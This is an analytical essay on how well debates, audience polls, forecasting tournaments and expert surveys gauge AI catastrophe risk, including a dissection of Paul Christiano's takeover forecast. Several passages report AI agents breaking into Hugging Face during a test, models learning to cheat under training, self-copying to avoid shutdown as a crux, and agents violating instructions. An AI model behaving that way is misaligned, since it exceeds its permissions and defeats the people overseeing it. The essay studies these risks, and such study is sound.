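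Even that figure is unreliable, because the voting system failed at the end of the night and the organisers asked people to vote by email. It is unclear how many did. The swing could have come entirely from opponents replying at a higher rate than supporters. Suppose an audience of 1,000 has 670 people for the motion and 330 against, and nobody changes their mind. If half of the supporters reply (335 people) and 57% of the opponents do (188 people), support among the replies is 335 out of 523, or 64%. Opponents who felt they had won the argument may well have been slightly more likely to reply.

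### Winning by swing

The Munk Debates, like several other series, award victory to the side that gains the most votes between the first poll and the last. This rule rewards persuasion, whereas counting only the final votes would favor the side that started with more support. But headlines announcing the winner are easy to misunderstand. LeCun and Mitchell won in Toronto even though nearly two-thirds of those who voted at the end still disagreed with them.

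The rule also favours the side that starts with less support, because it has more people to convert. In Toronto, 67% of the audience supported the motion at the start and 33% opposed it. If both teams had been equally persuasive, and one person in ten on each side had switched, the motion would have lost 6.7 points and gained 3.3, a net loss of 3.4. The official result was almost exactly that, so the vote is not good evidence that either team argued better.

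A net swing also hides how many people moved in each direction. In that example a tenth of the audience changed sides, but the totals moved by only about three points. The organiser's notice gives the result as 3% of the audience changing their opinions, which would be true only if nobody had moved the other way. Kestin and Soares's survey avoids this problem because they matched each person's two answers and could separately count those who moved up and those who moved down.

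Swings can be much larger and still be hard to interpret. In March 2016, Intelligence Squared US held a debate in New York on the motion "Don't Trust the Promise of Artificial Intelligence". The critic Andrew Keen and the computer scientist Jaron Lanier spoke for the motion, while Martine Rothblatt, head of a biotechnology company, and James Hughes, executive director of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, spoke against it. The moderator told the audience that they were active participants, mainly because they would vote, according to the transcript from Open to Debate, as the series is now called. Matsakis (2016), in *How to Turn NPR Fans Into Artificial Intelligence Cynics*, described a largely white, middle-aged crowd and wrote that the woman in the next seat abstained from the first vote and was asleep by the end.

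In the hall, support for the motion rose from 30% to 59%, opposition fell from 41% to 30%, and the undecided fell from 29% to 11%. This was a clear win for the sceptics, but they clearly lost the vote among online viewers, who heard the same arguments. Vice reported that 57 of them voted for the motion and 87 against, or 40% to 60%. That result isn't evidence that the online viewers were unmoved, because it comes from 144 people who chose to vote and has no published starting point. They may have been keener on technology to begin with.

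An attendee writing for IEET, the institute that Hughes ran, offered other explanations for the size of the swing in the hall. The motion's phrasing confused people, and some who distrusted AI may have first voted "against" because they thought they were voting against AI, then corrected themselves later. Others may have voted insincerely in the first round so that their side would appear to gain. The writer thought Hughes and Rothblatt had the better arguments, and so had a motive to look for excuses. Still, the complaint about wording is fair, because anyone who made that mistake and then fixed it would have counted as a convert.

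Some of these faults are easy to avoid. At a debate on AI at the University of Bath in 2018, the audience voted anonymously with handheld clickers before and after, and nobody saw the results until voting had closed, so people couldn't copy the majority. Bryson, a computer scientist who spoke at the debate, noted afterwards that people who attend AI events there are mostly optimistic about technology. More of the audience thought AI was incompatible with democracy than thought it was bad for society. A vote on a single for-or-against motion would not have revealed this odd combination.

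A vote can also miss a large change of mind. Someone who arrives thinking the chance of extinction is 90% and leaves thinking it is 50% may well vote for the Toronto motion both times.

### What experiments add

Experimenters can randomly assign people to different arguments, which event organisers rarely do. Nearly all of them have used written material instead of live speakers, so their results apply only loosely to panels.

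In the largest test, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Hoes and Gilardi ran three online experiments with a total of 10,800 people, mostly American. Some participants saw five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity. Others saw items about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about benefits, and a control group saw none. The extinction headlines raised belief that AI could cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. When Hoes and Gilardi used a ten-point scale, the effect was not statistically significant after they corrected for testing many hypotheses at once.

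The study mainly tested a common complaint about events on extinction, that they draw attention away from the harm AI does now. It found no consistent sign of this. Participants rated the present harms as more likely than the catastrophic ones whichever headlines they had read. Reading a few headlines is limited exposure, and a theatre evening on superintelligence might distract people from other worries where a headline doesn't, but the burden of proof now lies with those who make the complaint.

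In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms changes readers' opinions, and found that it makes little difference. As a check, they gave 97 people a packet of articles on catastrophic risks. Afterwards, those readers had a worse opinion of AI's effect on society and less faith in safety testing. The result was inconclusive on whether humans might lose control of AI, the subject closest to the articles. Hou and colleagues compared this group only with its own earlier answers. For safety testing and loss of control, they also asked different questions the second time, which could account for part of any change, so the finding about society is firmer.

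The most useful result for anyone planning a panel is that including counterarguments may change which way opinion moves. In the first of its polls, AI Impacts listed counterarguments beneath each argument for AI risk. 21 people lowered their estimate of the danger, often while calling the argument fairly compelling, while 7 raised it and 12 didn't change it. When AI Impacts removed the counterarguments, 20% raised their estimate and 15% lowered it, and the average rose by 1.3 points. The first poll was tiny, and AI Impacts itself calls the exercise scrappy. Even so, the pattern fits the results at Harvard, where one side had most of the time and estimates rose, and in Toronto, where the sides had equal time and support slipped. Audiences may respond partly to how many arguments they hear for each side, and not only to how good the arguments are.

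Appeals to authority seem to do badly. Expert opinion raised people's estimates the least of the arguments AI Impacts tested. That argument mentioned a 5% chance of extinction as an example, and since the average respondent had started at 24%, some may have lowered their estimates towards the experts' figure. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), by the consultancy Engagious, describes focus groups in July 2026 that heard warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found the warnings fairly convincing and conservatives did not. In August, Engagious replaced them with an account of how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and both groups took catastrophic risk more seriously. There was no control group, other parts of the script also changed, and Engagious was looking for messages that would win support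 for regulation. Still, panel organisers have some reason to prefer a speaker who can clearly explain a real incident over one who is famous.

Other audiences hardly change their views. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 AI experts, included readings on AI safety. Concern rose only slightly afterwards, by an amount that could easily be due to chance. Together with the result from the ten experts at Harvard, this is limited evidence that people who know the field don't shift much after another presentation of arguments they have probably met before. Lay people's views can also be hard to change. In a March 2024 experiment described by the University of California, Merced, respondents read that experts expected AI to threaten many jobs by 2026, 2030 or 2060. Those given 2026 were not significantly more alarmed than those given 2060.

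Changing a belief may not lead to action either. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the weakest theme for mobilising them, behind more immediate worries such as jobs and mental health. Some of the researchers work for organisations that campaign on AI, so they have an interest in knowing which messages work, and this finding must have been unwelcome to some people in their field.

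### Whether the effects last

The best evidence on how long persuasion about AI risk lasts is a blog experiment from around 2016, Scott Alexander's *AI Persuasion Experiment Results*. Alexander used the last digit of readers' birth dates to assign them to one of four essays on AI risk or to an unrelated essay about whether the universe is a simulation. Straight after reading, concern about AI risk had risen by an average of 0.5 on a ten-point scale. A month later about two-thirds of the effect remained, and all four groups were still more concerned than the group that read the unrelated essay. Concern rose by 0.8 among people with only a little prior knowledge, which weakly resembles the Harvard pattern, though Alexander didn't think the difference meant much.

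The participants were readers of a blog that often discussed AI risk, and they were fond of its author. One of them objected that people might have raised their answers out of politeness. Alexander had partly anticipated this and asked only half of the readers for their opinion beforehand, so the others had no earlier number to improve on. Both halves moved alike. Dropout is harder to dismiss, since the first survey had 3,627 participants and the follow-up had 2,347. If everyone who dropped out had gone back to their original opinion, the lasting gain of about 0.3 points out of ten would shrink to 0.3 × 2,347 / 3,627, or roughly 0.2 points.

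Studies on other subjects show that the measured effect of an argument can depend heavily on when researchers check for it. Conversations with a chatbot can weaken people's belief in conspiracy theories for at least two months. *Just the Facts* (2026) treats that persistence as a sign that participants were not merely telling the researchers what they wanted to hear. In *Durable attitude change using active processing*, Sheen (2025) had a chatbot argue for a legal market in kidneys, using one of four styles of argument, while a control group wrote a paragraph about their own views. All four styles had an immediate effect, and most still had one after a week. By the seventh week, only the arguments told as stories still had an effect, although some change was still detectable at eighteen weeks when the groups were combined.

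Sheen's explanation is that conversation makes people put arguments into their own words and answer objections, and that opinions formed this way last longer. If so, a library discussion for twelve people might have a more lasting effect than an evening in a theatre, where most people only listen. No one seems to have tested that for AI risk. Sheen also found that people who remembered the conversation vividly had shifted more, but that how accurately they remembered the argument made no difference. This should worry organisers who want to inform, because people could leave with a lasting opinion without knowing the reasons for it.

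### How to evaluate a panel

When an event has more applicants than seats, the organiser can create a control group with little extra work by surveying everyone who applies, drawing the seats by lot and surveying both groups again afterwards. It would be better still to invite the applicants who didn't get seats to a talk on another science that evening, so that both groups go out and listen to an expert. Alexander similarly gave some readers an unrelated essay. The comparison has to include everyone who won a seat, even those who stayed at home or left early. Dropping them would reintroduce self-selection, because the people who stay to the end are likely to be the ones who enjoyed it.

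Detecting a change in belief takes more people than most organisers would guess. A common rule of thumb is 16 × σ² / δ² people in each group, where σ is the standard deviation of the answers (how widely they vary) and δ is the smallest effect worth detecting. If risk estimates have a standard deviation of 25 points and the smallest effect worth detecting is 6 points, each group needs 16 × 625 / 36, or about 278 people. Also asking people for their estimates beforehand reduces this number, since most of the variation was there from the start. If earlier and later answers correlate at 0.8, each group needs 278 × (1 − 0.8²), or about 100 people. A single talk the size of the Harvard one would barely suffice, but the organiser of a lecture series can pool several evenings.

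The questions need as much care as the sample. AI Impacts found that people gave lower estimates when they chose between ranges than when they typed a number, so the format has to stay the same throughout, and nobody should compare results across events that used different formats. Organisers should ask separately about the overall probability of catastrophe, the probability if nobody intervenes, risk tolerance, and opinions on particular laws. In the Engagious groups, people backed the proposed rules whether or not they feared catastrophe, and a survey only about extinction would miss that. An organiser who wants to inform the audience could also ask people to write down the best argument against their own view, and have someone who doesn't know which group they were in mark the answers. Better answers would count as success even if nobody's estimate had changed. No audience survey can show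 whether an estimate moved towards the truth.

Someone other than the speaker, moderator or sponsor should analyse the answers, after stating publicly which result matters most and promising to publish it whatever it shows. The last survey should come at least two months after the event, because Sheen's results were much more favourable at week one than at week seven. Many people will have stopped answering by then. Sheen began with 632 participants and had 350 at week eighteen, a loss of 45%, so an organiser who needs 100 people per group at the end should start with about 180 per group and set aside money to pay them for the final questionnaire.

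## What can a panel establish about a disputed risk?

Even a careful audience survey measures only what the audience thinks. A good panel can teach listeners which arguments exist, what the speakers agree on, what would change each speaker's mind and what each will say on the record. It can't establish how likely an AI catastrophe is or how many experts expect one.

A panel doesn't need representative speakers to present the arguments about a risk, because an argument's soundness doesn't depend on how many people make it. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a contest in which teams wrote out their reasons for higher and lower estimates of the danger from AI and other threats. The main reasons about AI would fit on a page, and four speakers can cover them in an hour. Hadshar, who summarised them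 with the institute, records the sceptical points that killing everyone would be a huge logistical task and that an AI would have little reason to hunt down the millions who live in remote places. On the other side, a hostile system might need to succeed only once, and people might hand it control of critical systems because it ran them more efficiently.

Opponents may also agree on more than the audience expects, and a moderator who asks only for probabilities can miss this. In the tournament, superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions, mostly about near-term politics and economics) gave a median estimate of 0.38% for human extinction from AI by 2100, while AI experts gave 3%. But when asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to prevent various existential risks, both groups gave AI the largest share.

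A panel can also uncover cruxes, which are points of disagreement that would change someone's conclusion if they were settled. General questions about hopes and fears seldom reveal them. A moderator can instead ask each speaker to name an event that might happen by 2030 and would change their estimate of the risk, and to say by how much. If neither speaker can name one, the audience has learned how firmly they hold their views.

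Finally, speakers commit to positions in public. Paul Christiano, a member of the OpenAI Foundation's board, told a Toronto audience in November 2026 that developers may need to slow down or stop work along the current path. He was speaking only for himself, as Wiblin notes, but reporters can still ask him about that statement when OpenAI releases its next model.

### Four speakers and a divided field

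Suppose 80% of experts think AI poses a serious risk of catastrophe, 20% think it doesn't, and an organiser draws four speakers at random.

| Speakers who hold the majority view | Calculation | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 of 4 | 0.8⁴ | 41% |
| 3 of 4 | 4 × 0.8³ × 0.2 | 41% |
| 2 of 4 | 6 × 0.8² × 0.2² | 15% |
| 1 or none | 4 × 0.8 × 0.2³ + 0.2⁴ | 3% |

An organiser who insists on two speakers from each side therefore presents a split that chance would produce only about 15% of the time, and an audience that assumes the panel is representative of the field will greatly overestimate the size of the minority. But 41% of randomly drawn panels of four would include nobody from the minority, so the audience would not hear the minority's reasons from someone who believes them. A randomly drawn panel would need 14 speakers to have a 95% chance of including at least one person from the minority.

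Even if a panel's speakers were chosen at random from the experts in a field, their views would reveal little about how the field as a whole is divided. Four random speakers would split two against two 37.5% of the time if experts were divided 50–50, and 15.4% of the time if they were divided 80–20, so seeing an even split should shift a listener's odds between those two possibilities by a factor of only 2.4. In practice organisers choose the speakers, so the mix of views on a panel is evidence about the organisers.

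Journalism scholars call even treatment of two sides false balance when it misleads. The best-known study is *Balance as Bias* (2004), in which Maxwell and Jules Boykoff examined 636 articles on global warming from four leading American newspapers. Slightly more than half gave about equal attention to the view that humans contribute to warming and the view that natural variation explains it, though climate scientists already overwhelmingly held the first view. In 2005, Sharon Dunwoody, a science journalism scholar at the University of Wisconsin, proposed weight-of-evidence reporting as a remedy. Reporters would still describe both positions but also tell readers which one most of the evidence and most experts support.

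Telling an audience how many experts hold each view helps less than one would hope. The psychologist Derek Koehler (2016) showed people how many economists on an expert panel agreed or disagreed with various propositions. Some also read a comment from one economist on each side. Those readers saw less difference between the propositions on which nearly all the economists agreed and the ones that divided them, even though they had the counts in front of them. A slide with survey results at the start of a debate on AI risk would probably lose some of its effect in the same way once two articulate people began to argue.

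There is no agreed count of expert opinion on the risk of extinction from AI, because it is unclear who the experts are. Climate scientists, by comparison, share a discipline and decades of measurements. Machine-learning researchers know how to build AI systems but have no special training in predicting catastrophes. Researchers who specialise in AI risk have thought about it longest, but many of them chose the subject because they were already worried. Superforecasters have a record of good predictions, but mostly on questions that had answers within a year or two. These groups give different estimates of the risk, so an organiser who weights a panel by expert opinion must first decide whose opinion counts, which is itself disputed.

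Giving each side of a debate on AI risk the same number of speakers is defensible if the host explains that the speakers represent arguments, not how many people hold each view. The host can then read out two or three survey results and say which group each one covers. This won't undo the effect Koehler found, but it is better than leaving the audience to judge the balance of opinion from the number of speakers.

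### What a majority in the hall is worth

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, showed in 1785 that a majority can be much more reliable than its members. Suppose 101 people vote on a question with two possible answers, and each has a 55% chance of picking the right one, independently of the others. The chance that at least 51 of them are right is

Σ C(101, *k*) × 0.55^*k* × 0.45^(101−*k*), summed from *k* = 51 to 101,

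which is about 84%. With 1,001 voters it is over 99.9%. But if each voter has a 45% chance of being right, the majority of 101 is right only 16% of the time, and the majority of 1,001 almost never. A larger crowd magnifies whatever tendency its members have.

Nobody knows whether the average member of a debate audience is more likely to be right or wrong about whether AI will cause a catastrophe, because the question has no answer yet and there is no record to check. The question may not have two clear answers either, because someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% could vote either way on whether AI "poses an existential threat".

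The assumption that voters judge independently is less realistic. People in a theatre have just heard the same speeches, and many of them follow the same podcasts and newspapers. If 101 voters in effect copy their views from five commentators, each 55% likely to be right, the majority is right about 59% of the time, hardly better than one commentator alone. With real crowds, the assumptions also imply far more confidence than a show of hands could justify on any question. If a hall of 1,000 divides 640 to 360 and each person is independently 55% likely to be right, the odds that the majority is right are (0.55/0.45)²⁸⁰ to 1, more than a trillion trillion to one. If each is 45% likely to be right, the odds against the majority are equally extreme.

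### The case for diverse groups

The political theorist Hélène Landemore makes a more optimistic argument in *Democratic Reason* (2013), based on how people think together as well as how their votes add up. Experts tend to share training and blind spots. A group whose members approach a problem differently can make progress where any one of them would get stuck. Since nobody knows in advance whose approach will matter, Landemore concludes that political decisions should involve many people, or people chosen by lottery.

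Part of the support for diverse panels comes from a model that Lu Hong and Scott Page published in 2004. In the model, problem-solvers look for the best solution, each with a different way of searching. When one can't improve on a solution, the next starts from there, so the group stops only when no member can improve on it. Under certain conditions, a randomly chosen group does better than a group of the best individuals, because the best often search in similar ways and get stuck in the same places. The mathematician Abigail Thompson objected in 2014 that the result is close to trivial and can't support the political conclusions people draw from it.

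The theorem assumes that everyone can recognise a better answer when somebody finds it. That is roughly true when a nurse on a citizens' assembly points out that a draft law leaves out hospitals. But if one member puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 2% and another at 20%, nobody can check which estimate is better.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* provides a partial test of the tournament's accuracy, scoring forecasts on the 38 of its 172 questions that have resolved. The median of participants' forecasts was much more accurate than the typical individual's, by about one standard deviation, but the pooled forecasts didn't clearly beat a formula that simply extended existing trends. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, while educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

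Averaging a panel's guesses reduces error only to the extent that the guesses differ. The squared error of the average equals the average squared error of the individual guesses minus their variance. If the true answer is 30 and three people guess 10, 20 and 60, their errors cancel and the average is 30. If they guess 10, 12 and 14, the average is 12 and almost all of the error remains.

Forecasts about AI have looked more like the second case. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) found a similar order over the 18 months to October 2026, with superforecasters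 and the public underestimating progress most, experts doing better, and company leaders being a little too optimistic. Todd had a stake in the result because he had argued in 2025 that human-level AI might arrive by 2030, but he counted his own forecasts among those that were too slow.

Crowds forecast well on many other subjects. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million questions on four forecasting platforms. Collective forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but they showed systematic bias in some highly consequential areas. Landemore's argument best supports using diverse groups to find objections, gaps and practical solutions. It gives little reason to trust such a group's estimate of the probability of human extinction, especially if all its members are making the same mistake.

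### When experts argue for months

The 2022 tournament lasted four months, compared with perhaps 90 minutes for a panel, so it can help show whether speakers would converge if they had more time. Its 169 participants, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on various threats, forecast alone and then in teams. They explained their reasoning and could earn money both for accuracy and for persuading others.

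*Forecasting existential risks* (Karger et al., 2023) reports that the participants had exchanged millions of words by the end but had hardly changed their forecasts. For a catastrophe by 2100 in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, AI experts gave a median probability of 12% and superforecasters 2.13%. For AI-caused extinction, defined by the organisers as a human population below 5,000, the medians were 3% for the experts and 0.38% for the superforecasters.

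The organisers had no way to score forecasts for 2100, so they paid people for correctly predicting what other participants would say. Participants who did this well gave lower estimates of risk, but they may not be better judges of it. Superforecasters did better than experts mainly because they were good at predicting one another, and they are a small community who often discuss forecasts together. On the 38 questions that resolved, participants' accuracy did not correlate significantly with their estimates of long-run risk.

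Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues suggest in the published version, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (2025), that participants looked for evidence that confirmed what they already thought, and did so more on questions about the distant future, where nobody would soon prove them wrong. The participants most worried about AI made extreme long-run forecasts but not extreme short-run ones, and they overestimated how worried everybody else was.

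Participants gave more mundane explanations. In the comments below the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, one recalled waiting more than a week for replies from a dozen mostly anonymous users, and another doubted that such a subject could be discussed well in written threads. Commenters also noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and that 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement in which concern about AI is common. The expert results therefore reflect the views of a particular group of people who were willing to finish.

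In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with a smaller group and a more conversational format. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes this project, which brought together 11 people who were worried about an existential catastrophe from AI and 11 who were sceptical. In an adversarial collaboration, opponents work together to try to agree on what evidence would settle their dispute. Over eight weeks, the participants read, wrote and held video calls. The sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project, and the worried group spent 31.

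The worried group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Many participants did not attribute even those changes to their opponents' arguments. Each side could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding was not the main cause of the disagreement. The sample was small and lopsided. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, and the worried participants were referred by effective altruists and staff of Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that paid for the project.

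The project did produce a much better description of the disagreement. Both groups expected AI to outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, with median probabilities of 88% and 90%. They disagreed about what would follow. The worried group expected that around 2045 AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, while the sceptics expected this around 2450. Their estimates for a broad set of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years were fairly close, at 40% and 30%. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the worried group from what happened to large mammals when humans arrived.

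One of the strongest cruxes was whether METR or a similar testing group would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown, but the institute expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between the two sides' risk estimates. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a sceptic puts the risk at 0.1%, thinks such a finding is 5% likely, and would raise her estimate to 1% if it happened. Her new estimate would be ten times higher but still 19 points below that of someone at 20%. The institute's researchers add that if one question could be expected to settle such a dispute, the two sides would already disagree less.

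The sceptics said they would respond more to demonstrations than to theory. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. That is closer to a demonstration than anything available in 2023, although it is different from an AI surviving on its own and resisting shutdown. A panel that reunited some of the 22 to discuss the break-in would be worth attending.

### Asking many experts instead of four

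Expert elicitation means systematically collecting forecasts from many specialists. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys its members repeatedly rather than putting them on a stage. Researchers can therefore see how opinion changes over time. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares answers from summer 2025 with answers from April and May 2026. Both experts and superforecasters had raised their expectations of AI's effect on society by 2040, and superforecasters had raised theirs about twice as much. By spring 2026, experts most often compared AI to a technology of the century, such as electricity.

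The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that the median expert surveyed by LEAP in May and June 2026 put the chance that AI would cause the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity at 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100. The estimate for 2100 depends heavily on the pace of progress. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), also from the institute, gives it as 2% if AI remains only a capable assistant through 2030 and 10% if by then it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks. Two panellists who say 2% and 10% may therefore agree about how dangerous a given machine would be and differ only about when it will arrive.

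A separate study defined catastrophe more broadly than LEAP, so its numbers, which seem much more alarming, are not directly comparable. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026) reports a project by MIT FutureTech and the MIT AI Risk Initiative that used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasoning and revise their answers. The 272 participants judged 18 of 24 types of risk each more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. The project defined a catastrophe as over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or damage to democracy or privacy on a civilisational scale. LEAP's threshold is the death of a tenth of humanity, or about 800 million people.

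| Experts | Event | By | Estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI experts in the 2022 tournament | AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years | 2100 | 12% |
| LEAP, 2026 | AI catastrophe on about the same scale | 2100 | 5% |
| LEAP, 2026 | AI-driven event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | 2050 | 62% |
| MIT Delphi study, late 2025 | Over a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or civilisation-scale damage | 2030 | Over 10% for 18 of 24 risks |

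A panellist could truthfully cite any row as what experts think. The first two rows also show how much the choice of experts matters. They probably differ because the institute asked different people in a somewhat different way. AI is unlikely to have become less dangerous between 2022 and 2026, when it was advancing faster than most forecasters had expected.

Surveys can also mislead. After LEAP's launch, commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* pointed out that it had misdescribed one result. The institute had asked what share of panellists would later choose each of several scenarios, then presented the answers as the probabilities of those scenarios. A panellist may expect a quarter of her colleagues to choose a scenario without giving it a 25% chance. The institute corrected the wording. Lay answers are even less reliable, and a moderator learns almost nothing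 by asking an audience to call out its probability of doom. In a public survey that accompanied the 2022 tournament, people's estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when they answered in odds, such as "1 in 1,000", than when they answered in percentages.

### Scientific assessments

An expert assessment aims to set out what the research supports and what it leaves unresolved. About a hundred experts contributed to the first International AI Safety Report, published in January 2025. Yoshua Bengio chaired it, and 30 countries and several international bodies nominated the members of its advisory panel. The International AI Safety Report states that some experts consider loss of control implausible, some consider it likely, and others consider it unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention. It does not settle the dispute, but readers learn that all three positions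 exist and can follow the references, while an audience listening to four speakers might hear only two of the positions.

According to Finlay (2026), in *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, all 193 United Nations member states established a scientific panel on AI by resolution, with 40 researchers from different regions and disciplines. The panel released its first, preliminary assessment on 1 July 2026, days before governments met in Geneva to discuss AI. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) lists seven areas the assessment covers, from the direction of AI research to human rights and child safety. The warnings reported in dpa-AFX's *UN Experts' First Global AI Study Warns Of Technology's 'too High' Risks* include a lack of reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems and growing evidence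 of AI agents violating their instructions.

Finlay, who heads the Partnership on AI, an association of AI companies and other groups, argues that scientific findings gain authority because other people can challenge and revise them. A written assessment is clearly easier to challenge and revise than a panelist's remark. Someone who thinks a paragraph is wrong can find the study behind it and press for a change in the next edition, while someone who disagrees with a panelist may only get to ask a follow-up question.

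Sceptics can fairly object that the UN panel and the safety report are less independent of each other than they look, because Bengio co-chairs the panel and chairs the report. He also argued in Toronto in 2023 that AI is an existential threat. The panel has 40 members to make its membership broad, and the others provide a check. An assessment may also support only a limited claim about the risk. At the launch, Bengio said that science cannot currently guarantee that increasingly capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm, which someone could accept whether they put the risk at 0.1% or 50%.

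Assessments are also slow. According to Xinhua, the UN panel acknowledged that governments may miss their chance to act if they wait for clear evidence. Public events have a real advantage here because AI changes quickly, and a lecture in November can cover what happened in October.

### Taking apart a forecast of takeover

Christiano opened his first Hinton Lecture on 9 November 2026 with what he called his most important sentence, that "there is a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He co-invented a method that made chatbots practical, and until 2026 he headed safety at the American government's AI testing centre, so his opinion deserves attention, but it is still one person's opinion. The sentence also combines a forecast with an argument that the audience has to judge separately.

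The forecast is about AI systems that pursue their own goals and decide what happens on Earth, as people do now, with nobody able to stop them. Christiano thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die, but his definition of a takeover doesn't require deaths. He didn't attach a number to "high". He told the audience that he has no quantitative model or class of similar events to count, and that any figure would be a subjective opinion. Infobae reported that in September he had put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three, so a listener who took "high risk" to mean 80% would have badly misunderstood him.

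He gave the audience one figure, which was that the result would be something like a coin flip if developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could. He hoped the real chance was much lower, because they won't do that. Wiblin's introduction to the recordings weakens this condition, giving the risk as perhaps 50% without significant additional precautions, and then omits it when describing efforts to drive the risk "down from 50%". The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whom the blogger thezvi quotes in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026), summarised Christiano's view as a one-in-three chance, without any slowdown, of AI powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year. That is the chance of a different event, since an AI able to overthrow a government might never try to.

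Most of the lectures were about how an AI takeover could happen. It would require three main steps: AI becomes powerful enough soon, it tries to take control, and it succeeds. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the steps have probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6, each given the one before. Their product is 0.15, which happens to match Christiano's September figure. A listener who accepts the last two probabilities but gives the first only 0.1 arrives at 3%, and could find the whole lecture on AI's motives convincing while still disagreeing with its opening sentence.

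Christiano's case for the first link relies on AI speeding up AI research, so that each improvement hastens the next. In BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), he argues that AI brought more progress in mathematics in October than the previous decade had, and that machine learning may be next, though he grants that it is messier and depends more on scarce computing power. He also cites a test built on freelance jobs of about ten hours, on which the share of AI systems' work that was acceptable rose from under 2% to around 40% in a year. These performance measurements are good evidence that AI is improving fast, but it is a judgement that the improvement will become a self-sustaining acceleration. Christiano put the probability of that at about two in three, up from one in two a couple of months earlier, and said that his data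 deserved low confidence.

The best data are private. According to Infobae, Christiano told the audience that three METR researchers had spent weeks inside Anthropic reviewing such data and had reached a similar conclusion, but couldn't publish the results. Listeners have to take that on trust. It would help if people not employed by a company regularly published a figure for how much faster its research goes with AI than without it.

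The second link has public evidence, but people interpret it differently. Christiano argues that training teaches models to pursue high scores, and that penalising cheating sometimes teaches them to cheat more cleverly. He pointed to the agents that broke into Hugging Face during a test. He also said that those agents did not treat humans as obstacles to overcome and did not aim to take over completely, both of which a takeover would require. To judge whether more capable models would do both, a listener would want to know how often behaviour like the break-in occurs across many tests, whether it becomes more common as models improve, and whether it persists after developers try to train it away.

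The third link has the least evidence because nobody can test it directly. Christiano expects AI to have advantages in hacking, persuasion, robotics and new weapons. A listener could learn something from exercises in which defenders try to contain a capable AI on isolated computers, and from how long companies take to notice and stop real incidents.

An opposing speaker might have challenged Christiano on any of this, but some apparent opponents would have addressed a different claim. Antena 3's *Avertismentul unui membru din conducerea OpenAI* presents Christiano's warning about AI takeover alongside the view of Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and author, who sees serious dangers from AI but no credible scenario for human extinction in the short term. Both could be right, since a takeover need not kill everyone. A moderator would have had to ask Marcus about takeover to find out whether they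 disagree.

Waiting won't settle much either. If people are still in charge in November 2029, someone who gave takeover a 1% chance will have assigned 99% to what happened, and someone who gave it 15% will have assigned 85%. Those probabilities differ by a factor of less than 1.2, so three years without a takeover would be only weak evidence for the sceptic's view. Christiano's estimate of a two-in-three chance that AI research will keep accelerating is much easier to test, if the companies release the figures.

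## How does a citizens' assembly on AI work?

Members of a citizens' assembly have several days to question forecasts they doubt, whereas someone at a lecture may get only one question. DemocracyNext now counts more than 1,000 assemblies, juries and similar forums worldwide with members chosen by lottery, though only a small share have dealt with AI.

One of the best documented citizens' assemblies on AI met in French-speaking Switzerland in November 2025. The AI centre of EPFL, the federal technology institute in Lausanne, organised it with the University of Geneva. Demoscan, a Swiss association that specialises in choosing citizens by lot, designed and ran the meetings. The final report, EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), describes the process in detail from the first letter to the last vote.

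### From 7,000 letters to 40 members

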